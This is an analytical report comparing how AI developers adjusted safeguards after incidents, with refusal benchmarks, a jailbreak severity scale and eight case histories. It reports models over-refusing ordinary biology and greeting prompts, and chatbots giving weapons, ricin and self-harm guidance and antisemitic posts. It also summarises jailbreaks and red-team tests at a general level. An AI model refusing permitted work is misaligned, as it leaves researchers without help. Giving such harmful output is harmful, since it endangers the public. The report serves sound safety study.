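LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* points to the same problem with a different design. Fourteen experts adapted 61 routine tasks from published research and wrote 46 fictional tasks that resembled ordinary research but hid a biological hazard. LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with a hidden hazard.

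Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than tasks with hidden hazards. LatchBio attributes this to keywords. Real virology papers are full of words such as "pathogen", while the hidden-hazard tasks were deliberately written to avoid them. A test with more obvious hazards would have made the filters look better, but someone planning harm could also avoid those words.

The filters also acted before the model could reason about the request. GPT-5.5 itself refused 4% of the routine tasks, while a filter on OpenAI's servers blocked another 40%. When LatchBio asked models to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hidden hazards, compared with 13% when they did the work. This small improvement is based on the few cases that the filters let through.

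Individual users describe similar trouble. In The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, Mike Famulare, who studies disease modelling at an institute within the Gates Foundation, says the classifier on Claude Fable 5 fired at the start of nearly every session, once when he had typed only a greeting. He says the system switched him to an older model each time without telling him. In the forum thread *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a user says Claude paused a chat after they asked it to model the spread of hantavirus in the United States, and offered to continue with an older model. Another user replied that nobody could tell an amateur disease researcher from a home-grown bioterrorist without an interview.

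Such stories can't show how often this happens, since people rarely post about a chat that went well. They are relevant to developers' motives, though, because being mocked for blocking "hello" is bad press. A developer that only wanted to avoid embarrassment would loosen its classifiers, but Anthropic made Fable 5's cyber classifiers stricter than those on earlier models.

### A severity scale based on uplift

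Anthropic explained that decision when it relaunched Fable 5, which the US government had restricted over a reported jailbreak, as Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) describes. Because defenders and attackers use many of the same techniques, Anthropic sorts requests about hacking into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, help attackers far more than defenders.
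- High-risk uses, such as writing working attacks on software flaws, are part of a security tester's job. Fable 5 blocks them until Anthropic can check who is asking.
- Low-risk uses include finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. Anthropic wants to allow these but blocks a large fraction of them.
- Benign uses include debugging and fixing known flaws.

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that it blocks. Requiring a request to look clearly safe lowers the chance that a dangerous one gets through but causes more false alarms. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. In RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues measured something like the biological equivalent, but they tested models from before Fable 5.

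Alongside these rules, Anthropic proposed a way to grade jailbreaks, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It is a draft, and Anthropic has asked for criticism. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores add up to the level:

1. Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output as good as an expert's, or output that greatly speeds up experts.
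2. Breadth: how many kinds of target or attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
3. Ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
4. Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that took specialists months to find and that they have kept confidential gets zero.

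If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw at that time would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw and an attacker would gain nothing from the model.

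This is close to the definition of uplift, and it doesn't depend on how much attention a jailbreak attracts. A screenshot of Claude explaining a hacking trick from a standard textbook would be CJS-0 even if a million people shared it. A technique known to only one researcher could reach a high level if it reliably found new flaws in banking software. Anthropic also leaves out jailbreaks that make Claude reveal its system prompt, which the company publishes anyway.

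Publicity reasonably affects the discoverability score, because attackers can read a public jailbreak too. Anthropic can raise the final level if it thinks the scores understate the danger, for example when a jailbreak has no quick fix, but it can't set the level below what the scores give. Outside pressure, such as a frightening news story, could therefore lead Anthropic to raise a level, but a lack of news coverage couldn't lead it to set one below what the scores give.

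A bigger difficulty is that the cyber scale compares each jailbreak with the tools available at the time of scoring, so the baseline changes over time. Suppose ten companies release models that can all find the same dangerous flaws. A jailbreak of any one of them would score zero because the attacker could use the other nine, even though the ten models together have made attackers much stronger. For weapons, Anthropic avoids this problem by measuring uplift against the tools of 2023. The cyber scale helps a company decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it is a poor measure of how much danger AI has added overall.

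The scale also covers only hacking. Anthropic has not proposed an equivalent for biology, where it is harder to test how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, or for hateful and sexual output, where uplift is mostly irrelevant.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

The strongest evidence for doubting Anthropic's stated priorities comes from its own August Risk Report. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the failure. Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers, which it uses in training. From May 2025, when it first released models with the special safeguards, until April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on any of this traffic. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged about 133 million messages with the models.

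The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the usual records did not reveal the problem. Outside vendors had hired the contractors, and Anthropic concedes that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers it worries about. It writes that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them.

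Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them on the same system, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate safety testing. Sixty-two is a reassuringly small number for so much traffic, but the count depends on one model's ability to recognise danger, and a careful attacker would have avoided obvious requests.

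Anthropic's main worry is that other gaps like this exist, and the blogger thezvi agrees that this is the right concern. Thezvi would now guess that anyone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may only have found a route where the classifiers weren't running. In the report's second example, a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low.

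These failures fit the earlier point that a safeguard against a rare harm looks the same whether it works or fails. They don't show that Anthropic cares more about slurs than about pathogens. xAI's faulty update to Grok was live for 16 hours before the public reaction forced the company to act, while Anthropic's gap lasted eleven months. The comparison is imperfect because Grok was posting in public and the contractors worked in private, where even a stream of slurs would have attracted little notice. Still, a developer that relies on complaints to find failures will fix the embarrassing ones first, whatever its priorities.

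The gap also weakens the evidence from attack tests. Outside testers attack the public product, which for eleven months had protection that tens of thousands of other users didn't have. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of security practices, after incidents in such tests.

Anthropic chose to publish all this. Constantin notes that most coverage of the report led with a different finding, that Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". The press passed over the biological failure, at least at first.

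### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to warn investors in their filings about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face legal liability for misleading statements. The filings are therefore a more careful record of what worries a company than its press releases. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these filings with AI incidents in public databases. For 1,901 incidents, they checked whether the company involved had named that type of risk in its filings before the incident, and whether it did so in its first filing afterwards.

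In half of the cases, the company had done neither. That share ranged from 30% to 42% for a group of risks that includes cyberattacks and weapons, fraud, and systems that make errors, and from 55% to 64% for a group that includes toxic content, discrimination and privacy. It was above 95% for disinformation and damage to public debate. Companies were therefore more likely to have warned investors about cyberattacks and weapons than about toxic content, the opposite of what we would expect if the complaint were true.

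The difference has probably shrunk. Discrimination and toxic content that harms a social group went unmentioned in 85% of incidents before 2024 but in only 3% since. Allmendinger and colleagues give no equivalent recent figure for weapons. Their weapons category also includes cyberattacks, which can cost a company money directly, so the result may have little to do with weapons.

Allmendinger and colleagues also tracked whether companies' filings changed after an incident. Most of the incidents in their databases come from news reports, so if bad publicity changed what companies worry about, the next filing should often mention a risk that the previous one left out. This happened in only 99 of 1,049 cases, and only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to add wording about the specific product or harm. Companies instead widened their warnings at around the same time, after ChatGPT's release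 in late 2022, which suggests that they were responding to something they all faced. The researchers could not separate the effect of the release from that of new laws.

They argue that companies mention a harm in their filings once it can cost them money through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. People who suffer discrimination can sue, but no particular person can sue over damage to public debate, which companies almost never mention. This matches the worked example, in which a developer neglected uplift because outsiders bore most of the loss.

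The study provides little evidence about the companies with the strongest safeguards, because it covers only companies that file with the US securities regulator. It leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet, Google's parent. Five companies account for 76% of the incidents, and one of them is Tesla, whose incidents mostly involve cars. Language models did most of the sorting, although a person who checked samples usually agreed with the results.

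A warning to investors isn't a safeguard, because a company can copy a paragraph about cyberattacks from one year's filing to the next without changing anything in its products. Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that one of its systems had already failed in that way. Of the companies' existing warnings, 45% stayed word for word the same after an incident of the kind they described.

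## What developers did after incidents: case histories

Companies rarely changed their warnings to investors after an incident, but they can change a safeguard without mentioning it in a filing. Eight episodes between 2024 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare what went wrong, who exposed it, how long the developer took to respond, which safeguard it changed and whether the change lasted. If effort follows headlines, we would expect developers to respond within days to embarrassing outputs and slowly, or not at all, to dangerous ones.

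Private chats can stay hidden for a year, so the length of a delay depends on when counting starts. Unless stated otherwise, the delays below are counted from when the problem became public.

### Embarrassing pictures and posts

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini chatbot asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 and of America's founding fathers, and Gemini drew some of them as people of colour. The pictures spread on X from about 20 February, and on 22 February Google stopped Gemini from drawing people. Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive responsible, explained the next day that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. Shares in Google's parent company fell by about 4% the following Monday, although it is unclear how much of the fall was due to the pictures.

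Google responded in about two days by switching off the generation of pictures of people. The repair took much longer. In late August 2024, Google let paying users generate pictures of people again, with a new image model and a ban on realistic pictures of identifiable people and of children.

xAI was even faster in July 2025, when it switched off Grok's text replies on the evening of the antisemitic posts. Users had exposed the fault, and the safeguard that changed was the system prompt, which takes little work to edit.

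xAI had already had a similar failure in May 2025, when Grok inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised to publish its prompts, review changes more strictly and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The antisemitic posts came less than two months later. In November 2025 Grok told users in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been for disinfection. xAI fixed this quickly, as it had the earlier failures, and French prosecutors added the posts to an existing investigation.

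Grok also shows how one company responded to both kinds of harm. xAI released Grok 4 in the same week as the antisemitic posts, and forum users soon reported that it would explain how to make a nerve agent and give instructions for self-harm. One of them said that xAI had classifiers meant to catch such requests but that they worked poorly. xAI later said that its safeguards made Grok 4 robustly refuse harmful requests. xAI stopped Grok from replying within hours of the antisemitic posts, but it kept Grok 4 on sale while people were reporting the weapons answers.

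This case is one of the better pieces of evidence for the complaint, though it rests on a few users' tests. One forum user dismissed the missing safeguard as safety theater. Others replied that xAI itself was relying on the safeguard, so its failure showed carelessness, however serious people thought the risk was.

### Abuse images and self-harm

xAI took longer over the sexualised images. In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok alter a photograph in someone else's post, and many users asked it to undress women and girls. Victims, journalists and campaigners complained at once. On 9 January 2026 xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, 11 days after the start of the period in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate later estimated that Grok had made 3 million sexualised images. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned the creation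 of unlawful images into a premium service.

By 14 January, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and Britain's communications regulator had opened an investigation. X then announced that it had stopped Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing, even for paying users. This change limited the model's output, whereas the earlier one had limited access. The June investigation found such images still on the platform, which suggests that the second change did not fully work.

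Press coverage was heavy from the beginning, so it doesn't explain why xAI acted in January rather than December. The threat from governments grew over those two weeks and is probably the better explanation. The episode also shows that a company responds slowly to publicity about a fault when it comes from a feature the company wants. Image editing attracted users, whereas the antisemitic replies were not a product anyone at xAI had to defend.

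Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that the chatbot had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from telling his family. OpenAI wrote that day that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones. It released parental controls on 29 September, 34 days after the lawsuit and 171 days after Raine's death. Parents could link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT was unavailable and get an alert if the system detected signs of acute distress.

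OpenAI also updated the model with help from mental health clinicians. In October it reported that the update had cut the share of unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%, by its own measurements. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, and in January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages so it could apply stricter settings to minors.

These protections have lasted and grown, but how well they work is less clear. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found significantly more harmful responses from GPT-5 in ChatGPT than from its predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI released GPT-5 before the lawsuit, so the finding is weak evidence about the parental controls, but it does show how a new model can undo a developer's progress on the old one.

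Afterwards, OpenAI did not treat every output likely to make headlines as a danger. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive because of mental health concerns and would now relax the restrictions, including by allowing erotica for verified adults. The company later postponed the erotica. Still, a developer trying mainly to avoid embarrassment would hardly have announced that plan seven weeks after a family sued OpenAI over their son's death.

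### Stricter weapons safeguards without a scandal

Anthropic introduced its strictest safeguards although no incident had prompted them. Its classifiers for CBRN weapons were running when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's tests had not shown that the model could give a novice serious help with a weapon, but the company could no longer rule this out from the results, which was enough under its framework to justify the stricter protection.

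No newspaper investigation, lawsuit or attack had forced Anthropic to adopt its new measures. Some coverage mentioned them only in passing, such as eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*, an article about a competitor. The case therefore counts against the strong version of the complaint, that developers shift their safeguard efforts only in response to bad press.

Reputation may have been one of Anthropic's motives. The company had published its framework in 2023, so releasing the model without the safeguards would have risked breaking a public promise. Concern for its image can lead a company to work on weapons risks if it has publicly committed to doing so.

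The safeguards have stayed in place, although they did not cover contractors for eleven months, and Anthropic made them much broader for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. Blocked questions went to a less capable model. The alternative was to delay the launch for weeks or months while researchers made the classifier more precise.

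Anthropic then loosened the block. Over several weeks it rewrote the rules that define which content the classifier should catch, consulted outside experts and retrained the classifier. It released the new version on 7 August. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 handed about 85% fewer biology questions to the other model than before. Questions about lab results or symptoms now mostly get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked.

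The Wall Street Journal had published its investigation of ChatGPT's answers about biological weapons less than two weeks earlier. A developer that followed headlines would have been reluctant to allow more biology questions in August. However, the story was mostly about OpenAI, and Anthropic had started work on the change before the story appeared. The pressure on Anthropic came from doctors and scientists whose questions it was blocking. Digital Trends reports, citing the Journal, that Claude's restrictions had interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

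### OpenAI's biology rating

OpenAI also acted before the press did, although its record since then is less clear. Internal tests in 2024 reportedly showed that long questioning could lead ChatGPT to give increasingly dangerous biological guidance. In June 2025 the company warned that its upcoming models might soon give meaningful help of this kind to people with little scientific training. Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of the o3 model to reach the High level in the company's framework. OpenAI said it was increasing its safety testing.

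OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In July the company applied the safeguards for that level to ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, connects OpenAI's warning about the tool to the growing competition to build such tools. In August OpenAI applied the same safeguards to the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. In the model's system card, OpenAI says it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice in this way and calls the decision precautionary.

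A month after GPT-5's release, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited experienced testers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would make the model answer all ten of OpenAI's biology and chemistry test questions from a fresh chat. This was almost eleven months before the Journal's story.

Employees meanwhile kept finding problematic answers from GPT-5, according to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's report. Antena 3's *Chatboții AI știu să creeze arme biologice letale* reports that some users asked how to spread pathogens as an aerosol and got instructions. Another got detailed instructions for making ricin, then said he intended to kill his parents. OpenAI closed all of these users' accounts without telling the authorities.

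OpenAI says it notifies the authorities when a conversation suggests an imminent and credible risk to others. It is hard to see why the ricin case did not qualify, unless the Journal's sources left out something that made the threat less credible. Antena 3 also reports that people asked Claude, Gemini and Grok similar questions, and that it was unclear which users were planning harm and which were only testing the chatbots.

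The most damaging claim is that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, after its staff had flagged the model as high-risk that summer. The Decoder reports this, citing the Journal, but doesn't say what the lower rating was or whether any safeguard changed with it. OpenAI's public documents don't show a downgrade. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents, compared versions of the GPT-5 page after OpenAI edited it and found the biology wording unchanged. Digital Trends reports that the newer GPT-5.6 models also carry the High label.

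Both accounts could be true if the Journal was describing an internal assessment separate from the public label. In that case, OpenAI may have kept every safeguard and changed only its estimate of the danger. Or it may have quietly relaxed some safeguards, which would fit the executives' reported wish to refuse fewer health researchers. Only OpenAI's internal records could show which happened. If safeguards did weaken, they did so when newspapers weren't covering the issue, which would roughly fit the complaint that safeguards follow headlines.

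OpenAI announced no changes after the public exposure in July 2026. According to Pearl, it replied that its models are built to decline harmful requests, that it evaluates them before release, and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. All of those measures already existed. The bans also came before the story, since the company had found at least some of these users itself. It had to find the hundreds of known cases among about 2.5 billion prompts a day.

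### Fixes that followed experts' tests

In the summer of 2025, David Relman, a hired tester, found a weapons problem in a chatbot, which led its developer to add some safeguards before release. Relman told the New York Times that he considered them insufficient. The safeguards and the length of the release delay are not public, so nobody else can check whether the fix worked.

Other tests in the same article, which The Star reprinted, can be checked a little further. A scientist in the American Midwest asked Google's Deep Research tool for a protocol for making a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and received about 8,000 words, not all of them accurate. Google later told the Times that its newest models would no longer answer the more serious questions scientists had asked its chatbots, including this one. It also said its biologists considered another set of Gemini answers, about airport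 security and threats to livestock, to be harmless public information.

Kevin Esvelt, the geneticist behind the White House demonstration, told Anthropic about Claude's answers on a microbe that threatens agriculture, and the company adjusted Claude's filters. When the Times asked Claude about the same microbe, it refused to answer and suggested continuing with an older model. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford said the switch was deliberate, because older models are less likely to give harmful information. That may be true on average, but in this case the older model described the best conditions for the microbe to destroy a major crop.

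The White House demonstration is a test of whether official attention changes weapons safeguards. Almost three years later, the Times tried a standard jailbreak on ChatGPT, which then discussed details of the same virus. OpenAI says it regularly looks for such weaknesses. The virus would have been an obvious candidate for special protection because it had alarmed the White House, so either OpenAI hadn't given it any or the protection failed against a known jailbreak.

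Esvelt, who has advised both Anthropic and OpenAI, thinks companies can't fix problems that no expert has warned them about. If he is right, weapons safeguards depend less on the amount of press coverage than on how many specialists have time to test them and permission to report what they find.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic staff. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls, which limit who may receive a technology, against a particular leading AI model.

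Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the concern in detail. At that point Anthropic could say only that officials seemed to have learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later identified the trigger as a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to Claude. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

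A partner's technical report and a government order caused the suspension, not a news story. The outage was worldwide because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it had to shut out Americans as well.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak gave little uplift. Several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. On Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks, help that weaker models also give would score close to zero. Anthropic had an incentive to present the jailbreak as minor, but outsiders can easily test the claim because the other models are publicly available.

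Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The U.S. government lifted the export controls on 30 June (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. The suspension had begun within hours of the order, while the new classifier took up to 18 days.

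Anthropic made wider changes at the same time. It started a programme for security researchers to report jailbreaks, set up a team to monitor the reporting channels day and night, and offered the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards. It describes some of these changes as an extension of nearly two years of joint testing, so they cannot all be attributed to the order.

Anthropic later relaxed some of the tightened safeguards. It reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1, released in September, partly because users may now have the model find software flaws, though not write code that exploits them. Amazon's researchers had mostly got Fable 5 to find flaws, so twelve weeks after the order Anthropic was openly offering much of the ability that had prompted it. This looks like a sensible correction if the original danger was slight. It also fits Kuran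 and Sunstein's account of safety rules that follow alarm rather than risk, although in this case the alarm spread among officials.

The largest effort came before the order. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms also spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards. Developers have rarely spoken publicly about reassigning staff to work on a particular kind of uplift, and in this case no headline preceded the move.

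### Laws that followed

Governments have legislated faster on abuse images and self-harm than on weapons advice. After the Grok images, the European Union banned AI-made child sexual abuse material and AI-made intimate images of people without their consent. It added the ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal, to a law that otherwise mostly postponed duties under its AI Act. The British Parliament had already made it an offence in 2025 to create such intimate images of adults, and ministers hurried the offence into force in early 2026.

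Some laws that arrived around the time of a scandal had been passed or introduced before it. In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's request, became law in May 2025, seven months before the Grok images. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots on 13 October 2025, 48 days after the Raine family sued OpenAI. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Legislators had introduced the bill that January, after an earlier death linked to a Character.AI chatbot, so the Raine lawsuit can at most have helped it through its last stages.

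Antena 3 reports that no federal law requires American AI companies to restrict or report requests for weapons instructions. Federal law does forbid chatbots to generate child sexual abuse material. Developers therefore risk prosecution if they neglect abuse images, but for neglecting weapons advice they mostly risk embarrassment and a lawsuit that the plaintiff would struggle to win.

DonanımHaber's *ChatGPT, yüzlerce kullanıcıya biyolojik silah tarifi verdi* describes two bills in Congress. One would give developers of advanced models seven days to report security incidents involving CBRN threats to the Commerce Department. The other would let the Department of Homeland Security slow down or shut off AI systems that seriously threaten national security, with fines of up to $20 million a day for companies that refuse. Members of Congress introduced both bills before the Journal's investigation,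 which has added to their momentum, according to DonanımHaber.

### Comparing the speeds

The table compares the eight cases. Its third column gives the time to the first change, measured from public exposure or, for Fable 5, from the government's order.

| Case | Who exposed the problem | Time to first change | What changed | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's pictures of people (2024) | Users on X | About 2 days | Google switched the feature off | Google restored it after 6 months, with new limits |
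| Grok's antisemitic posts (2025) | Users on X | Hours | xAI stopped the replies, then edited the system prompt | Grok denied the purpose of gas chambers 4 months later |
| Grok's sexualised images (2025–26) | Victims, journalists and campaigners | 11 days | Access limits, then limits on output | Investigators still found such images in June 2026 |
| ChatGPT and self-harm (2025) | A family's lawsuit | 34 days for parental controls | Account controls, then model training | Yes, with additions |
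| Claude Opus 4 and CBRN weapons (2025) | Nobody outside; Anthropic's own tests | In place at release | Classifiers | Yes, apart from the contractor gap |
| ChatGPT's biology answers (2025–26) | Staff, then the Wall Street Journal | Before exposure | Account bans and extra safeguards | Unclear, given the reported downgrade |
| Relman's tests (2025) | A hired expert | Before release; length unknown | Unspecified safeguards | Unknown |
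| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Amazon's researchers, then the US government | Hours to suspend, 18 days to restrict | Access, then a classifier | Partly loosened in September |

The type of change predicts a developer's response time better than the type of harm does. Developers switched off Gemini's pictures of people, Grok's replies and Fable 5 within two days, because switching something off needs no new technology. Changes that needed a new filter or new product features took weeks, whether they addressed hacking, sexual images or self-harm. Anthropic released a more precise biology classifier 59 days after launching Fable 5, and Google took more than three times as long to let Gemini draw people again.

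Some of the pattern supports the complaint that safeguards follow headlines. Google and xAI voluntarily switched off features in response to stories about embarrassing outputs from Gemini and Grok, whereas the press investigations of April and July 2026 drew statements defending existing safeguards. In none of the eight cases did a developer voluntarily withdraw a model from the public because it had given weapons advice, and the only withdrawal over uplift followed a government order.

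Developers had often put safeguards against weapons misuse in place before any incident. Anthropic blocked nearly all biology questions in Fable 5, effectively switching off a feature before anyone had complained about it, and paying customers lost the use of it. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5 before the model had any users. Case histories of responses to incidents miss this kind of work, because when it prevents an incident there is no response to record.

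The set of cases is also badly skewed. They are known because someone reported them, and Anthropic supplies much of the evidence about itself. Quiet fixes are invisible, and they are probably more common for weapons, where a company that describes a fault in detail might help an attacker. As an invented example, suppose a developer finds 40 faults in its weapons safeguards through its own testing and repairs each in 10 days without telling anyone. Journalists uncover two more that lasted a year. Outsiders would see an average delay of 365 days, while the true average would be

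(40 × 10 + 2 × 365) ÷ 42 ≈ 27 days.

Slurs in public threads have less of this problem, because users see most of the faults. Comparing known cases will therefore make developers look slower to fix weapons faults than they are, even if the delays are the same for both.

Speed is also a poor measure of effort because it leaves out how many people worked on a fix. Suppose two engineers spend one day rewriting a system prompt, and 20 engineers spend 18 days training a classifier. The prompt change is 18 times faster, but it takes 2 person-days of work and the classifier takes 360. xAI's fastest repair may have been among those in the table that took the least work, and the company had to make another repair within months.
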